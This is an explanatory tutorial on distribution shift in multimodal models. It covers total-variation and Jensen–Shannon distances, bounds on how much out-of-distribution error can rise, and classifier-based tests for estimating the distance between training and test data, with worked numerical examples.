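# Distribution shift in multimodal models: total-variation distance, out-of-distribution error and how to test for it

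## Terms and ideas needed to follow a robustness test

A multimodal model is a machine-learning model that takes more than one kind of input, most often images and text. Its developers train it on a large collection of examples, and other people then use it on different data, such as photographs from a different camera, questions in a different language, or scans from a hospital that contributed no training data. Any difference between the training data and the data the model is used on, whether in the kinds of examples or their proportions, is a distribution shift. A model's error usually changes when the data shift, and a robustness test measures by how much.

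### Two distributions, two gaps

Statisticians treat a dataset as a sample from a probability distribution. Here, each example consists of an image, a text (such as a question) and the correct answer. The training examples come from the training distribution, P, and the examples on which the model is tested or used come from the test distribution, Q. Data from P are called in-distribution (ID), and data from a Q that differs from P are called out-of-distribution (OOD). Researchers have only samples from P and Q, not the full distributions.

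A model's expected error on a distribution, or generalisation error, is its average error on fresh examples from that distribution. If every answer is either right or wrong, this is the probability of a wrong answer, and testers estimate it by the share of wrong answers in a test set. Free-form answers need a scoring rule first. *Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts* (Oh, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses the win rate, which is the share of queries on which a judge (GPT-4 in the paper's experiments) prefers the model's response to a reference response.

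The finite-sample gap is easy to confuse with the shift gap. The finite-sample gap is a model's expected error on fresh ID data minus its error on its own training examples. The shift gap is its expected error on Q minus its expected error on P. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gets 2% of its training examples wrong, 8% of fresh examples from P and 15% of examples from Q. The finite-sample gap is then 6 points and the shift gap is 7. A tester who compared only the training error with the error on Q would find a rise of 13 points and could not tell how much of it came from each gap.

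This division matters when choosing a remedy. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in their survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, explain that training-set error approaches expected error on P given enough examples from P. However, more examples from P don't guarantee that it will approach expected error on Q. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes error on Q as error on P plus a term for the change in distribution, and notes that classical learning theory deals only with the gap between training-set error and error on P. Measuring the shift gap also requires keeping the model fixed, because further training between measurements may itself lower accuracy on older data (forgetting).

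One well-known experiment uses "generalization gap" in a different sense. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard collections of labelled images, by repeating the original collection procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. They split the drop into three parts: an adaptivity gap, which comes from researchers tuning their models against the old test set for years; a distribution gap, which is another name for the shift gap; and a "generalization gap", which is only the random error from sampling a finite new test set. With 10,000 images, that sampling error is about one point either way at 95% confidence, far too little to explain the drop. Tuning also explained it poorly, since the models with the best old scores,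 which were the most likely to have benefited from tuning, lost less accuracy than the weaker ones.

That left the distribution gap, even though the experiment was designed to keep it at zero. Image selection seems to have caused much of the drop in accuracy. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest images from their candidate pool, they recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly. Their classifiers are old now, but a tester who assembles a "same distribution" test set by hand still risks introducing a shift through the choice of examples.

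### Two kinds of model, and what "OOD" refers to

A contrastive image–text model scores how well an image and a text match, but does not generate text. The standard example is OpenAI's CLIP (2021). One network, called an encoder, turns the image into a list of numbers, a second encoder does the same for the text, and the score is the similarity of the two lists. Training uses images with their captions, and each step raises the scores of true pairs and lowers the scores of mismatched ones. To classify a photo, a user writes one sentence per class, such as "a photo of a bus", and picks the class whose sentence scores highest.

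A multimodal large language model (MLLM) takes images and text as input and writes an answer. Oh and colleagues describe it as usually having three parts: a visual encoder, a projector that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model accepts, and the language model, which produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers use visual instruction tuning to teach the model to converse about images. They show it an image, an instruction and a desired response, and adjust it so that each token of that response becomes more probable given the image, the instruction and the tokens before it.

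Both kinds of model can go through more than one stage of training, so "out-of-distribution" (OOD) has to be defined relative to a particular stage. A contrastive model is pretrained on image-text pairs and may later be fine-tuned on a smaller set of labelled images. In an MLLM, the language model and often the visual encoder have already been pretrained before instruction tuning begins. Oh and colleagues take the instruction-tuning data as P, so their experiments count an English question translated into German, Chinese, Korean, Greek, Arabic or Hindi as shifted text, even though the language model's pretraining text may well have contained all six languages. A claim that a model "copes with OOD data" is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester names the stage. If that stage is pretraining, outsiders often can't check the claim, because many developers do not publish the data.

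### What can shift

Write X for the input, an image with a question, and Y for the right answer.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of X changes while the rule that maps X to Y stays the same. For example, a model that answers "Is anyone on the crossing?" about street photos may be trained mostly on daylight photos but used on many night ones. The inputs have changed, but the right answer for any given photo has not. Zhao would also call this a subpopulation shift, since only the proportions of two existing groups have changed.

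A concept shift changes the correct answer for the same input. For example, a user photographs a parking sign and asks, "Can I park here on Sunday?" If the city then ends free Sunday parking without replacing its signs, the correct answer to the same photo and question changes from yes to no. Recognizing the image more accurately would not help the model. Tamang and colleagues use the term more broadly to include new classes, such as a fox shown to a classifier trained only on cats and dogs.

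Correlation shift is a change in how often a cue agrees with the right answer, and it harms models that use the cue as a shortcut. Suppose the question is "Is the road wet?" and people in the training photos carry umbrellas almost only in the rain. In use, the photos come from a hot city where people carry umbrellas against the sun. Zhao analyses a toy model of this kind, in which one feature always determines the answer and another tends to agree with it, to a degree that varies from place to place. As an invented example, if the umbrella cue agrees with the right answer in 95% of training photos and 30% of photos in use, a model that relies on the umbrella alone has an expected error of 5% on P and 70% on Q. It would do very well on an ID test. Zhao points out that if the correlation is equally strong throughout the training data, there is no sign of the problem there either.

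These labels overlap. The umbrella case is also a covariate shift, because the road surface is visible in every photo and so the right answer for a whole photo never changed. Some researchers therefore prefer to contrast correlation shift with diversity shift. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) describes a diversity shift as one where test data come from a region of the input space absent from training, while the process that generates the data is unchanged. *OoD-Bench* (2021) compared existing OOD datasets along these two dimensions and found that most contain mainly one kind of shift, and that most training methods for OOD data did not do equally well on both groups of datasets. Good results on unfamiliar image styles are thus weak evidence that a model avoids shortcuts.

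When a model takes both images and text, it also matters which input's distribution changed. Oh and colleagues call it a visual shift when the distribution of images changes and that of texts hardly does, as with the night photos. A text shift is the reverse, as with the translated questions. In a joint shift, both distributions change, and the way images and texts go together may change too.

Each of these names rests on an assumption that a tester should check against the data. Calling a change a covariate shift, for example, means assuming that the right answer for any given input has not changed.

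### Total-variation distance

The total-variation (TV) distance expresses the size of a shift as one number. An event, in the language of probability, is any property that an example either has or lacks, such as "the photo shows night". The TV distance is the largest difference in probability that P and Q give to any one event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

(strictly a supremum, since with infinitely many events there may be no single largest). It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no outcomes in common. If the possible outcomes form a list, there is an equivalent formula:

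TV(P, Q) = ½ · Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|, summed over all outcomes x.

*On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) gives both forms. Both can be applied to a hypothetical photo collection that is 90% daylight and 10% night in training, and 60% daylight and 40% night in use.

| Lighting | Share in training | Share in use | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
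| Night | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Sum | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Half of 0.6 is 0.3. The event "night" gives the same result directly, 0.4 − 0.1. The sum is halved because it counts the same 30% twice, once as daylight's loss and once as night's gain. The same number also comes from pairing each training photo with a photo in use and making as many pairs as possible identical. At best, 60% of the pairs can match as daylight photos and 10% as night photos, leaving 30% that cannot match. Gibbs and Su list the general characterisation that TV distance is the smallest probability of a mismatch that any such pairing can achieve.

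The example assumes that daylight photos in use have the same distribution as daylight photos in training, and likewise for night photos, so that only the mix differs. If the camera changed as well, the total-variation distance between the full distributions of photos would be at least 0.3. It could be close to 1, because some property other than lighting might separate the two collections far better.

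TV distance is useful in robustness work because it limits how much a model's expected error can grow, but the limit is correct only if the TV value is on the scale the formula assumes. Gibbs and Su warn that some authors leave out the factor of ½, which gives values from 0 to 2 and a distance of 0.6 for the photo collection. *Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (Jakšić, 2018) uses the unhalved sum. A factor of 2 also appears in a related distance that Zhao presents for moving a classifier from one domain to another. This distance considers only events of the form "these two classifiers disagree". Readers can check the scale of a published value before using it in a formula by looking for the ½ in the definition or finding whether the maximum is 1 or 2. All TV values from here on use the scale from 0 to 1.

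"Total variation" can also refer to a property of a single function, the sum of all its rises and falls. Image processing uses it to measure roughness, for instance when removing noise from a picture. It does not compare two distributions, but a search for "total variation" and "images" will return many results about it.

### Jensen–Shannon divergence

Papers on multimodal models often report a different quantity, the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence. It is the average of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences of P and of Q from their even mixture M = (P + Q)/2, where the KL divergence of P from M is the average of ln(P(x)/M(x)) over examples x from P. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and JS runs from 0 to ln 2, about 0.693. It brackets the TV distance, and the TV distance brackets it:

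TV²/2 ≤ JS ≤ TV · ln 2.

Jakšić gives the same bounds as d²/8 ≤ JS ≤ d · ln √2, where d is the unhalved sum. The two forms differ only because d = 2·TV, which is why the convention needs checking. *DISCO* (2025), a paper on more efficient model evaluation, also derives a quadratic lower bound and a linear upper bound, but for the spread among several models' predictions.

The lower bound follows from Pinsker's inequality, by which a KL divergence in nats is at least twice the squared TV distance. M lies halfway between P and Q, so its TV distance from each is TV/2. Each KL divergence is therefore at least 2·(TV/2)² = TV²/2, and so is their average.

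For the upper bound, let t = |P(x) − Q(x)| / (P(x) + Q(x)) for each outcome x. Each outcome adds M(x) times a function of t to the JS divergence. That function is convex and equals 0 at t = 0 and ln 2 at t = 1, so it is at most t·ln 2 on this range. Summing M(x)·t over all outcomes gives the TV distance, so JS ≤ TV·ln 2.

For the photo collection, M is 75% daylight and 25% night. The KL divergences are about 0.072 for P and 0.054 for Q, so JS is about 0.063, between the bounds of 0.045 and 0.208. Someone who knows only that JS is 0.063 can conclude only that TV lies between 0.09 and 0.36.

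Units and square roots also cause confusion with JS. In bits (logarithms to base 2), the maximum of JS is 1, the upper bound becomes JS ≤ TV, and the lower bound becomes TV²/(2 ln 2). Some formulas, including the error bounds of Oh and colleagues, use the square root of the JS divergence. For the photo collection, the square root is 0.25, while the divergence itself is 0.063.

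## How much extra error a given total-variation distance allows

TV distance limits how far a model's error can rise because "the model gets this example wrong" is itself an event. For a fixed model, the event's probability is the error on P when examples come from P, and the error on Q when they come from Q. By definition, no event's probability differs between the two distributions by more than TV(P, Q), so

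err_Q ≤ err_P + TV(P, Q).

P and Q are distributions over inputs paired with their correct answers, because whether a model's answer is wrong depends on both. The same argument shows that error on Q is at least err_P − TV(P, Q).

Some scoring rules give partial credit, so the loss on an example can be any number from 0 to 1. The bound still holds, but the proof needs another step. Write ℓ(z) for the loss on example z (or the average loss, if the model samples its answers at random). Then

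err_Q − err_P = Σ (Q(z) − P(z)) · ℓ(z), summed over all examples z.

Where Q(z) is below P(z), the term is zero or negative, so dropping it cannot lower the sum. Replacing ℓ(z) with its maximum of 1 in the remaining terms cannot lower the sum either. The result is the total probability that examples gain when P changes to Q, which is TV(P, Q).

If the loss runs from 0 to some other maximum M, the rise is at most M times the TV distance. There is no such limit for a loss with no maximum, such as the negative log-probability of the right answer, which developers often use to train language models. The proof doesn't depend on how the model works, so the bound applies to both a linear classifier and an MLLM, as long as the model and the scoring rule stay the same on both distributions.

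### Separating changed inputs from changed answers

A tester often has plenty of inputs from Q but no right answers for them, which makes it useful to split the bound into a part about inputs and a part about answers. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, did this for classification with two labels, 0 and 1. Let f_P(x) be the probability that the right label for input x is 1 under the training distribution, and f_Q(x) the same probability under the test distribution. In the notation used here, their first theorem is

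err_Q ≤ err_P + d₁ + min( E_P|f_P − f_Q| , E_Q|f_P − f_Q| ),

where d₁ is a distance between the two input distributions. The last term is the average disagreement between the two labelling rules, taken over inputs from P or from Q, whichever average is smaller.

Under a covariate shift, the rules agree and the last term is zero. Under a pure concept shift, the inputs keep their distribution, so d₁ is zero and only the last term remains. In the parking-sign example, suppose 4% of users' questions are about Sunday parking and the city's decision reverses the right answer to all of them. Error can then rise by at most 4 percentage points. It rises by the full 4 points if the model used to answer all these questions correctly and still gives the same answers.

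Ben-David and colleagues use the unhalved distance, so d₁ = 2·TV. Their theorem is correct, but it allows twice as much for the input shift as it needs to. The slack enters in the last step of the proof, which compares the model's error against f_Q on the two input distributions. That step replaces the difference Q(x) − P(x) with its absolute value at every input x, so the sum counts the probability that some inputs lose as well as the probability that others gain. Keeping the sign, as in the proof above, halves the term:

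err_Q ≤ err_P + TV(P_X, Q_X) + min( E_P|f_P − f_Q| , E_Q|f_P − f_Q| ),

where P_X and Q_X are the distributions of inputs alone.

*On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (Siry, Webster and colleagues, 2020) also halves the bound, in a version that covers inputs and labels together, which is possible because error is never negative. In the paper's example, two distributions are about 1.24 apart on a scale from 0 to 2. The unhalved bound allows an error above 100%, so it gives no information. The halved bound allows a rise of 62 points, so it guarantees an error below 100% for any model whose error on P is below 38%.

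Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, restate the theorem with the doubled distance and call it the total variation distance. A reader who puts a TV value on the scale from 0 to 1 into that formula accidentally omits the factor of two and gets the tighter bound, which is also valid.

Splitting the bound into an input term and a label term can make it looser. The TV distance over whole examples is at most the input distance plus the label disagreement, because one can get from P to Q by changing the labelling rule first and then the inputs. The first step covers a distance equal to the label disagreement, and the second covers the input distance. The advantage of the split version is that its input term involves no labels.

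### What the bound allows in the photo example

In the invented photo collection, the share of night photos rises from 10% in training to 40% in use, a TV distance of 0.3. Suppose a model gets 5% of daylight photos and 25% of night photos wrong. Its error on P is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 25% = 7%, and its error on Q is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 25% = 13%. The bound allows an error on Q of up to 7% + 30% = 37%, so the actual rise of 6 points is a fifth of the 30 points allowed.

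The error rises by exactly the TV distance times the difference in error between night and day photos: 0.3 × (25% − 5%) = 6 percentage points. In effect, 30% of the photos change from day to night between training and use, and each change adds 20 percentage points of expected error. The table applies the same calculation to other invented models, three of which have the same 7% error on P.

| Error by day | Error by night | Error on P | Error on Q | Change | Upper bound on Q |
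|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 7% | 13% | +6 points | 37% |
| 7% | 7% | 7% | 7% | none | 37% |
| 7.5% | 2.5% | 7% | 5.5% | −1.5 points | 37% |
| 0% | 100% | 10% | 40% | +30 points | 40% |

Only the model that is always right by day and always wrong by night has an error equal to its bound. A bound that allowed less extra error than the TV distance would be false for this model, so the bound cannot be tightened for all models at once.

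The same calculation works for any two distributions. The shift gap is exactly the TV distance multiplied by the difference between two average errors. The first is the model's average error on the examples that became more common, weighted by how much probability each gained. The second, which is subtracted from the first, is its average error on the examples that became rarer, weighted by how much probability each lost. The TV distance measures how much of the data changed, but the gap depends just as much on whether the new data are harder for this particular model, which has to be tested.

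Someone who knows the overall error and both distributions, but not the error in each group, can still do better than 37%. The worst case for a model with 7% error on P is that all its mistakes fall on night photos. It would then be wrong on 70% of them, since 10% × 70% = 7%, and its error in use would be 40% × 70% = 28%. Siry and colleagues give a general formula for this kind of worst case:

err_Q ≤ λ · err_P + 1 − Σ min( λP(z), Q(z) ), for any λ ≥ 0.

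The tester may pick whichever λ gives the smallest value. With λ = 1 the formula is the TV bound, because Σ min(P(z), Q(z)) equals 1 − TV. With λ = 4 it gives 4 × 7% = 28% for the photos, since no kind of photo is more than four times as common in use as in training. Siry and colleagues caution that the formula, like the TV bound, requires the full distributions, which are hard to estimate from samples.

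### Inputs that never occurred in training

Now suppose users also start sending scanned documents, which the training data never included. Their inputs are then 50% daylight photos, 30% night photos and 20% scans.

| Kind of input | Share in training | Share in use | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight photo | 90% | 50% | 5% |
| Night photo | 10% | 30% | 25% |
| Scanned document | 0% | 20% | unknown |

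The TV distance is now 0.4, so the basic bound allows an error of up to 47%. The formula from Siry and colleagues, with λ = 3, lowers this to 3 × 7% + 20% = 41%. Using the separate errors for day and night tightens the bound further. Photos contribute 0.5 × 5% + 0.3 × 25% = 10 points of error in use. Scans contribute between 0 points, if the model gets them all right, and 20 points, if it gets them all wrong. The total error is therefore between 10% and 30%.

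More data from P cannot narrow that range, because samples from P never contain scans. A more exact estimate of the TV distance cannot narrow it either, because the distance does not depend on how well the model reads scans. Siry and colleagues show that a bound has to count the model as always wrong on the part of Q that is missing from P, unless one assumes something about the model and about how the labels behave there. Such an assumption may be reasonable. For example, someone could argue that an MLLM will read scans well because it may have seen many of them in pretraining. But its error on instruction-tuning data that contain no scans is not evidence for this.

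If a tester draws 400 scans at random from those that users send, and the model gets 160 wrong, its error on scans is about 40%, give or take 5 points at 95% confidence. Taking the errors on photos as known, the overall error in use is 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 18%, give or take 1 point. The 400 labelled scans have narrowed the range for the overall error from 20 points to 2. The core argument for OOD testing is that when the training data contain no inputs of a certain kind, theory cannot narrow this range without further assumptions, but a modest labelled sample of that kind can eliminate most of it.

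### Rare failures

The TV bound adds a fixed amount to the probability of any event, which makes it a poor guide to rare but serious failures. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer on 0.1% of training examples. A TV distance of 0.01 allows that rate to rise to 1.1%, eleven times as high. The original photo collection's TV distance of 0.3 allows it to rise to 30.1%.

For such failures it helps to ask how many times more likely an event can become. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, use a quantity from earlier work on domain adaptation, the weight ratio:

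ρ(ε) = the smallest value of P(E)/Q(E) over all events E with Q(E) ≥ ε

The quantity ρ(ε) is the smallest ratio (strictly an infimum) of an event's probability in training to its probability in use, among events with a probability of at least ε in use. The threshold ε leaves out events that stay rare in use. If ρ(ε) is 1/4, every event above the threshold had at least a quarter of its in-use probability in training, so a failure with a probability of at least ε in use had a probability of at least ε/4 in training.

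In the collection with only day and night photos, the ratio is 1/4 for every ε up to 0.4, because the share of night photos rose from 10% to 40% and nothing else grew as much. The dangerous answer can therefore become at most four times as common, rising from 0.1% to 0.4%, whereas the TV bound allowed 30.1%. By the same ratio, the overall error can rise from 7% to at most 28%, the same figure that Siry and colleagues' formula gave.

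A classic result gives a number of training examples that is enough, with high probability, to keep the error on P below ε when a learner picks a model from a limited class and fits every example. Aaronson and colleagues use the ratio ρ(ε) to extend this result to Q. They show that the learner should aim for an error of ε·ρ(ε) on P to keep its error on Q below ε. The number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/ρ(ε), so a ratio of 1/4 requires a little over four times as many.

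This guarantee no longer holds when the inputs include scans. Scans make up 20% of inputs in use and none in training, so ρ(ε) is 0 for every ε up to 0.2, and no number of training examples is enough to restore the guarantee. In the worst case, the probability of the dangerous answer is 20.3%, with 3 × 0.1% from the photos and 20% from the scans. Aaronson and colleagues say that a ratio of zero is realistic in most of the cases people care about, because test data often include inputs that never occurred in training.

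### Large distances with no extra error

Aaronson and colleagues also describe a shift that has the largest possible TV distance but should not increase the error. A network learns to tell cats from dogs on images whose top-left pixel is always red. In the test images, that pixel is always yellow. No test image could have come from the training distribution, so the TV distance is 1 and the bound allows any error up to 100%. But a network that ignores the pixel has the same error as before, if nothing else has changed.

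Their explanation is that only some features of the input matter. Let A be the set of features that either the model or the correct labelling rule uses. If A has the same distribution in training and in use, the model's error is the same, whatever happens to the other features. If the distribution of A changes, the proof at the start of this section applies to A alone, and the rise in error is at most the TV distance between the two distributions of A.

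Whether a shift is harmless depends on all the features the network uses, including any that don't determine the right answer. For example, a network could have learned to label cats and dogs correctly when the pixel is red and to swap the labels when it is yellow. It would be perfect in training and wrong on every test image. The umbrella model from the previous section has a milder form of this problem, because it relies on a cue that isn't part of the correct rule. Nobody can yet confidently list the features a large multimodal model uses, so the argument explains why big shifts are often harmless but doesn't show that a particular one is.

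A small measured distance can also mislead. In *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2006), Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues trained a program to label words with their parts of speech, using 100 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, and tested it on biomedical abstracts. They tried three ways of turning words into numbers. For each one, they estimated the distance between the two kinds of text by training a linear classifier to tell them apart, on a scale where 2 means perfectly separable.

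| Representation of the words | Distance (0 to 2) | Error on biomedical text |
|---|---|---|
| Original features, about 3 million | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| 200 random combinations of them | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| 200 combinations chosen to link the two kinds of text | 0.211 | 21.6% |

The random combinations brought the distance close to its minimum and more than doubled the error. (The paper's text gives their error as the lower of the two, which contradicts its table.) They made the two kinds of text look alike but lost information that the labelling task needed, so the loss on the training data rose from 0.003 to 0.254. The chosen combinations brought the distance just as low and kept more of that information. The table doesn't test the TV bound, because each row is a different model and the distance covers only what a linear classifier can detect. It does show why a distance computed on an internal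 representation should be read alongside the training error.

### Distances limited to a class of models

The TV bound has to hold for every possible pattern of mistakes, including patterns that no model under consideration would produce. Ben-David and colleagues (2010) object to the bound for this reason, and because TV distance between arbitrary distributions cannot be estimated accurately from finite samples. They instead consider only events that a given class of models, H, can produce. For example, H might be all linear classifiers on a fixed set of image and text features.

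Any two models in H disagree on some set of inputs. The HΔH-divergence ("H delta H") is based on the largest change in the probability of such a disagreement:

d_HΔH(P, Q) = 2 · max over h, h′ in H of | Pr_P[h ≠ h′] − Pr_Q[h ≠ h′] |.

Disagreement sets are events, so half of this divergence is never more than the TV distance between the inputs. The resulting bound, for any model h in H, is

err_Q(h) ≤ err_P(h) + ½ d_HΔH(P, Q) + λ.

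λ now stands for something new, the joint error: the smallest value of err_P(h*) + err_Q(h*) that any single model h* in H achieves.

The proof compares h with that best joint model h*. On Q, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree, so err_Q(h) is at most err_Q(h*) plus their rate of disagreement on Q. That rate is at most ½ d_HΔH higher on Q than on P. On P, the two can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most err_P(h) + err_P(h*). Adding these up gives the bound. The 2006 paper used a simpler distance, defined on the sets that single models in H pick out. Its proof applied that distance to the set where two models disagree, which need not be one of those sets. The 2010 definition fixes this by using the disagreement sets themselves.

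An example with invented figures for the day and night photos shows how much the restriction can tighten the bound. Suppose that any two models in H disagree on at most 10% of daylight photos and at most 30% of night photos. The move from P to Q shifts 30% of the photos, so the rate at which two models disagree can change by at most 0.3 × 30% = 9 points. Suppose also that the best joint model has an error of 3% on P and 6% on Q, so λ is 3% + 6% = 9%. The bound for the model with 7% error is then 7% + 9% + 9% = 25%, compared with 37% from the TV distance.

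The gain depends on H being small. If H is rich enough to contain two models that agree on all daylight photos and disagree on all night photos, half the divergence is 0.3, as large as the TV distance, and the bound becomes 7% + 30% + 9% = 46%. That is worse than the TV bound, which has no λ term when only the inputs shift. Redko and colleagues give an example with two overlapping sets of points that a linear classifier could not tell apart but a nonlinear one could separate fairly well, so the same data had a different divergence for each type of classifier. Large neural networks make H rich. Aaronson and colleagues point out that in the cat and dog example, a single pixel can be enough to bring a divergence of this kind to its maximum value.

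Estimating the divergence for a rich class also takes a lot of data. When Ben-David and colleagues replace the true divergence with an estimate from samples, they add a term to the bound that grows with the VC dimension of H, the largest number of inputs that models in H can label in every possible way. Their experiment used Amazon product reviews and linear classifiers with a VC dimension of 1,601. With 5,000 unlabelled reviews from each distribution, about what they had, the extra term is roughly 9.7 at 95% confidence, even though the quantity being bounded cannot exceed 1. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that they had far too little data for meaningful numbers, and use the theory only to predict the direction of effects. Those predictions held up well, with classifiers trained on reviews of more distant kinds of product making more errors on the clothing reviews used as the test.

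The term λ is the hardest to avoid because it includes an error on Q, which depends on correct labels from Q. Ben-David and colleagues treat λ as negligible in their experiment, reasonably arguing that one classifier could handle reviews of all products by weighting generally positive and negative words. They add that anyone with enough labelled data from Q to estimate λ would not need to adapt a model from P.

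Later work has kept some version of this term. The discrepancy distance, which Redko and colleagues trace to work by Mansour and others in 2009, extends the HΔH-divergence to other losses, including those for predicting a number instead of a class. For right-or-wrong scoring, it equals half the HΔH-divergence. Its bound can be tighter, but it includes the error on Q of the best model for Q, which again takes labels to estimate.

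Wang and Mao (2024), in *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation*, narrow the comparison further. They hold fixed the model whose error is in question and let only the model it is compared with vary. This suits a tester, who usually has one model to judge and no interest in the rest of the class. The result is never larger than the full divergence on which they base it. In the version based on KL divergence, and for losses between 0 and 1, their bound is

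err_Q ≤ err_P + √(2D) + λ,

where D is the restricted divergence. A factor of two is available here as well: a standard inequality for bounded quantities, Hoeffding's lemma, allows √(D/2), which is half as much. Wang and Mao note that λ can be very pessimistic when the labelling rule changes, and that a different term can replace it, namely the error that the true rule of one distribution makes on the other. That term needs labels from both distributions too.

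Redko and colleagues mark about two-thirds of the bounds in their survey as containing a term that cannot be estimated. For the scanned documents, λ includes the best joint model's error on scans. Measuring that error would take labelled scans, and anyone who has those can test the model on them directly.

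## Measuring the distance between training data and test data

In the photo example, we knew the shares of day and night photos, so we could calculate the TV distance directly. With real data, a tester has samples of the training and test data but doesn't know the underlying probabilities. The most practical way to measure the distance is to train a classifier to tell which of the two samples an example came from. The fewer mistakes it makes on new examples, the further apart the two distributions must be.

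### Training a classifier to tell the datasets apart

The procedure has four steps:

1. Take equal numbers of training and test examples, and label each one with its source.
2. Set some of them aside.
3. Train a classifier on the rest to predict the source.
4. Find the share of the held-out examples that it assigns to the wrong source. Call this error R.

The result is a lower bound on the distance:

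TV(P, Q) ≥ 1 − 2R.

To see why, let A be the set of examples that the classifier assigns to the test data. The classifier is wrong on training examples inside A and on test examples outside it. Half of the examples come from each source, so its error rate is R = ½·P(A) + ½·(1 − Q(A)), which rearranges to Q(A) − P(A) = 1 − 2R. Since A is an event, the TV distance is at least 1 − 2R.

For the photo collection, the best rule classifies night photos as photos in use and daylight photos as training photos. It is wrong on 10% of training photos and 60% of photos in use, so R is 35% and 1 − 2R is 0.3, which is the full TV distance.

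Suppose the distance is unknown, and a classifier has an error rate R of 10% on 1,000 held-out examples, 500 of them from each source. The bound is then 1 − 2R = 0.8. At 95% confidence, the margin of error on R is 1.9 percentage points. Because the formula doubles R, the margin on the bound is about 0.04.

Testing the classifier on unequal numbers of training and test examples can inflate the estimated distance. If 9,500 held-out examples come from the training data and 500 from the test data, a classifier that always answers "training" has an error of only 5%, so the formula 1 − 2 × error gives 0.9 even for identical distributions. Measuring the error rate on each source separately avoids this, because the total-variation distance is at least 1 minus the sum of the two rates. Here the rates are 0 on the training examples and 1 on the test examples, so this lower bound is 0.

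The other mistake is to measure R on examples the classifier trained on. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, divided one collection of photos at random into three parts and trained a network to tell the parts apart. With 1,000 images per part, it reached 100% accuracy on its training images by memorising them, but about 33% on held-out images, which is no better than chance. Near-duplicates can cause the same problem. If frames of one video appear in both the training and held-out sets, the classifier can recognise the video, so all the data from one video (or patient, or website) should go in the same set.

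### Lower bounds with a stated confidence

A tester who wants to claim that the distance is at least some value needs to allow for sampling error. Michel and Näf (2020), in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, construct estimates that exceed the true distance with a probability of at most α, such as 5%. Their simpler estimate is

1 − e_P − e_Q − z · √( e_P(1 − e_P)/m + e_Q(1 − e_Q)/n ),

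where e_P and e_Q are the classifier's error rates on m held-out training examples and n held-out test examples, and z is 1.645 for α = 5%. In the invented case, both error rates are 10% and m = n = 500. The square root is 0.019, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the distance is at least 0.77.

The method assumes that the examples are independent draws from P and Q, that the classifier learned from separate data, and that the samples are large. It assumes nothing about the shape of the distributions or the quality of the classifier; a poor classifier only lowers the bound. The formula becomes unreliable when errors are very rare. If the classifier makes no errors, the square root is zero and the formula gives a distance of exactly 1 with no margin, which no finite sample can justify.

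Most classifiers produce a score between 0 and 1 and assign an example to the test data if the score is above 0.5. Michel and Näf show that this cutoff can miss a real difference. In their example, P is a bell-shaped distribution in 12 dimensions, and Q is the same except that 1% of its examples come from a shifted copy, so the true distance is just under 0.01. They scored 10,000 examples from each distribution with a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees.

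| Cutoff | Examples from P above it | Examples from Q above it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4,879 | 4,850 | 0.65 |
| 0.7 | 13 | 75 | 0.0009 |

The classifier seems useless at the standard cutoff of 0.5, but at 0.7 it picks out a small group of examples that come mostly from Q. A deployment in which 1% of users send something new would give a similar result, so a tester who tries only the standard cutoff could miss the new inputs.

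Choosing the best-looking cutoff after seeing the results would overstate the distance, so Michel and Näf's second estimate corrects for that choice. It sorts all held-out examples by score and counts, at each position, how many of those so far came from P. For each candidate distance, it calculates how high these counts could plausibly go if only that share of the examples differed and the rest were in random order. The bound is the smallest candidate for which no count exceeds its limit. In the example, the bound is 0.0022, while the simpler estimate with a cutoff of 0.5 gives 0. Although 0.0022 is less than a quarter of the true distance, it is enough to establish that the two distributions differ.

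### Why a failed classifier proves nothing

All these values are lower bounds. If a classifier does no better than chance, R is 50% and the lower bound is 0, a bound that holds for any two distributions. The data may be nearly identical, or the classifier may be too weak, have too little training data or use the wrong features.

For the same reason, 1 − 2R cannot replace the TV distance in the bound err_Q ≤ err_P + TV. Suppose a model has an error of 7% on P and the classifier's R is 45%, so 1 − 2R is 0.1. The true distance could be 0.1 or 0.9, so we cannot conclude that the error on Q is at most 17%. A high value of 1 − 2R can show that the bound guarantees almost nothing, but no value can show that the guarantee is strong. If 1 − 2R is 0.8, for example, the TV distance is at least 0.8, and the bound cannot guarantee an error below 87% for this model.

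Without further assumptions, no method can reliably estimate the TV distance between high-dimensional distributions from a practical number of samples. For example, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible 10-by-10 images whose pixels are each black or white. If P and Q are both uniform over the same randomly chosen half of these images, their TV distance is 0. If P is uniform over a random half and Q over the other half, it is 1. But the samples look the same in both cases until some image appears twice, which becomes likely only after roughly 10¹⁵ draws.

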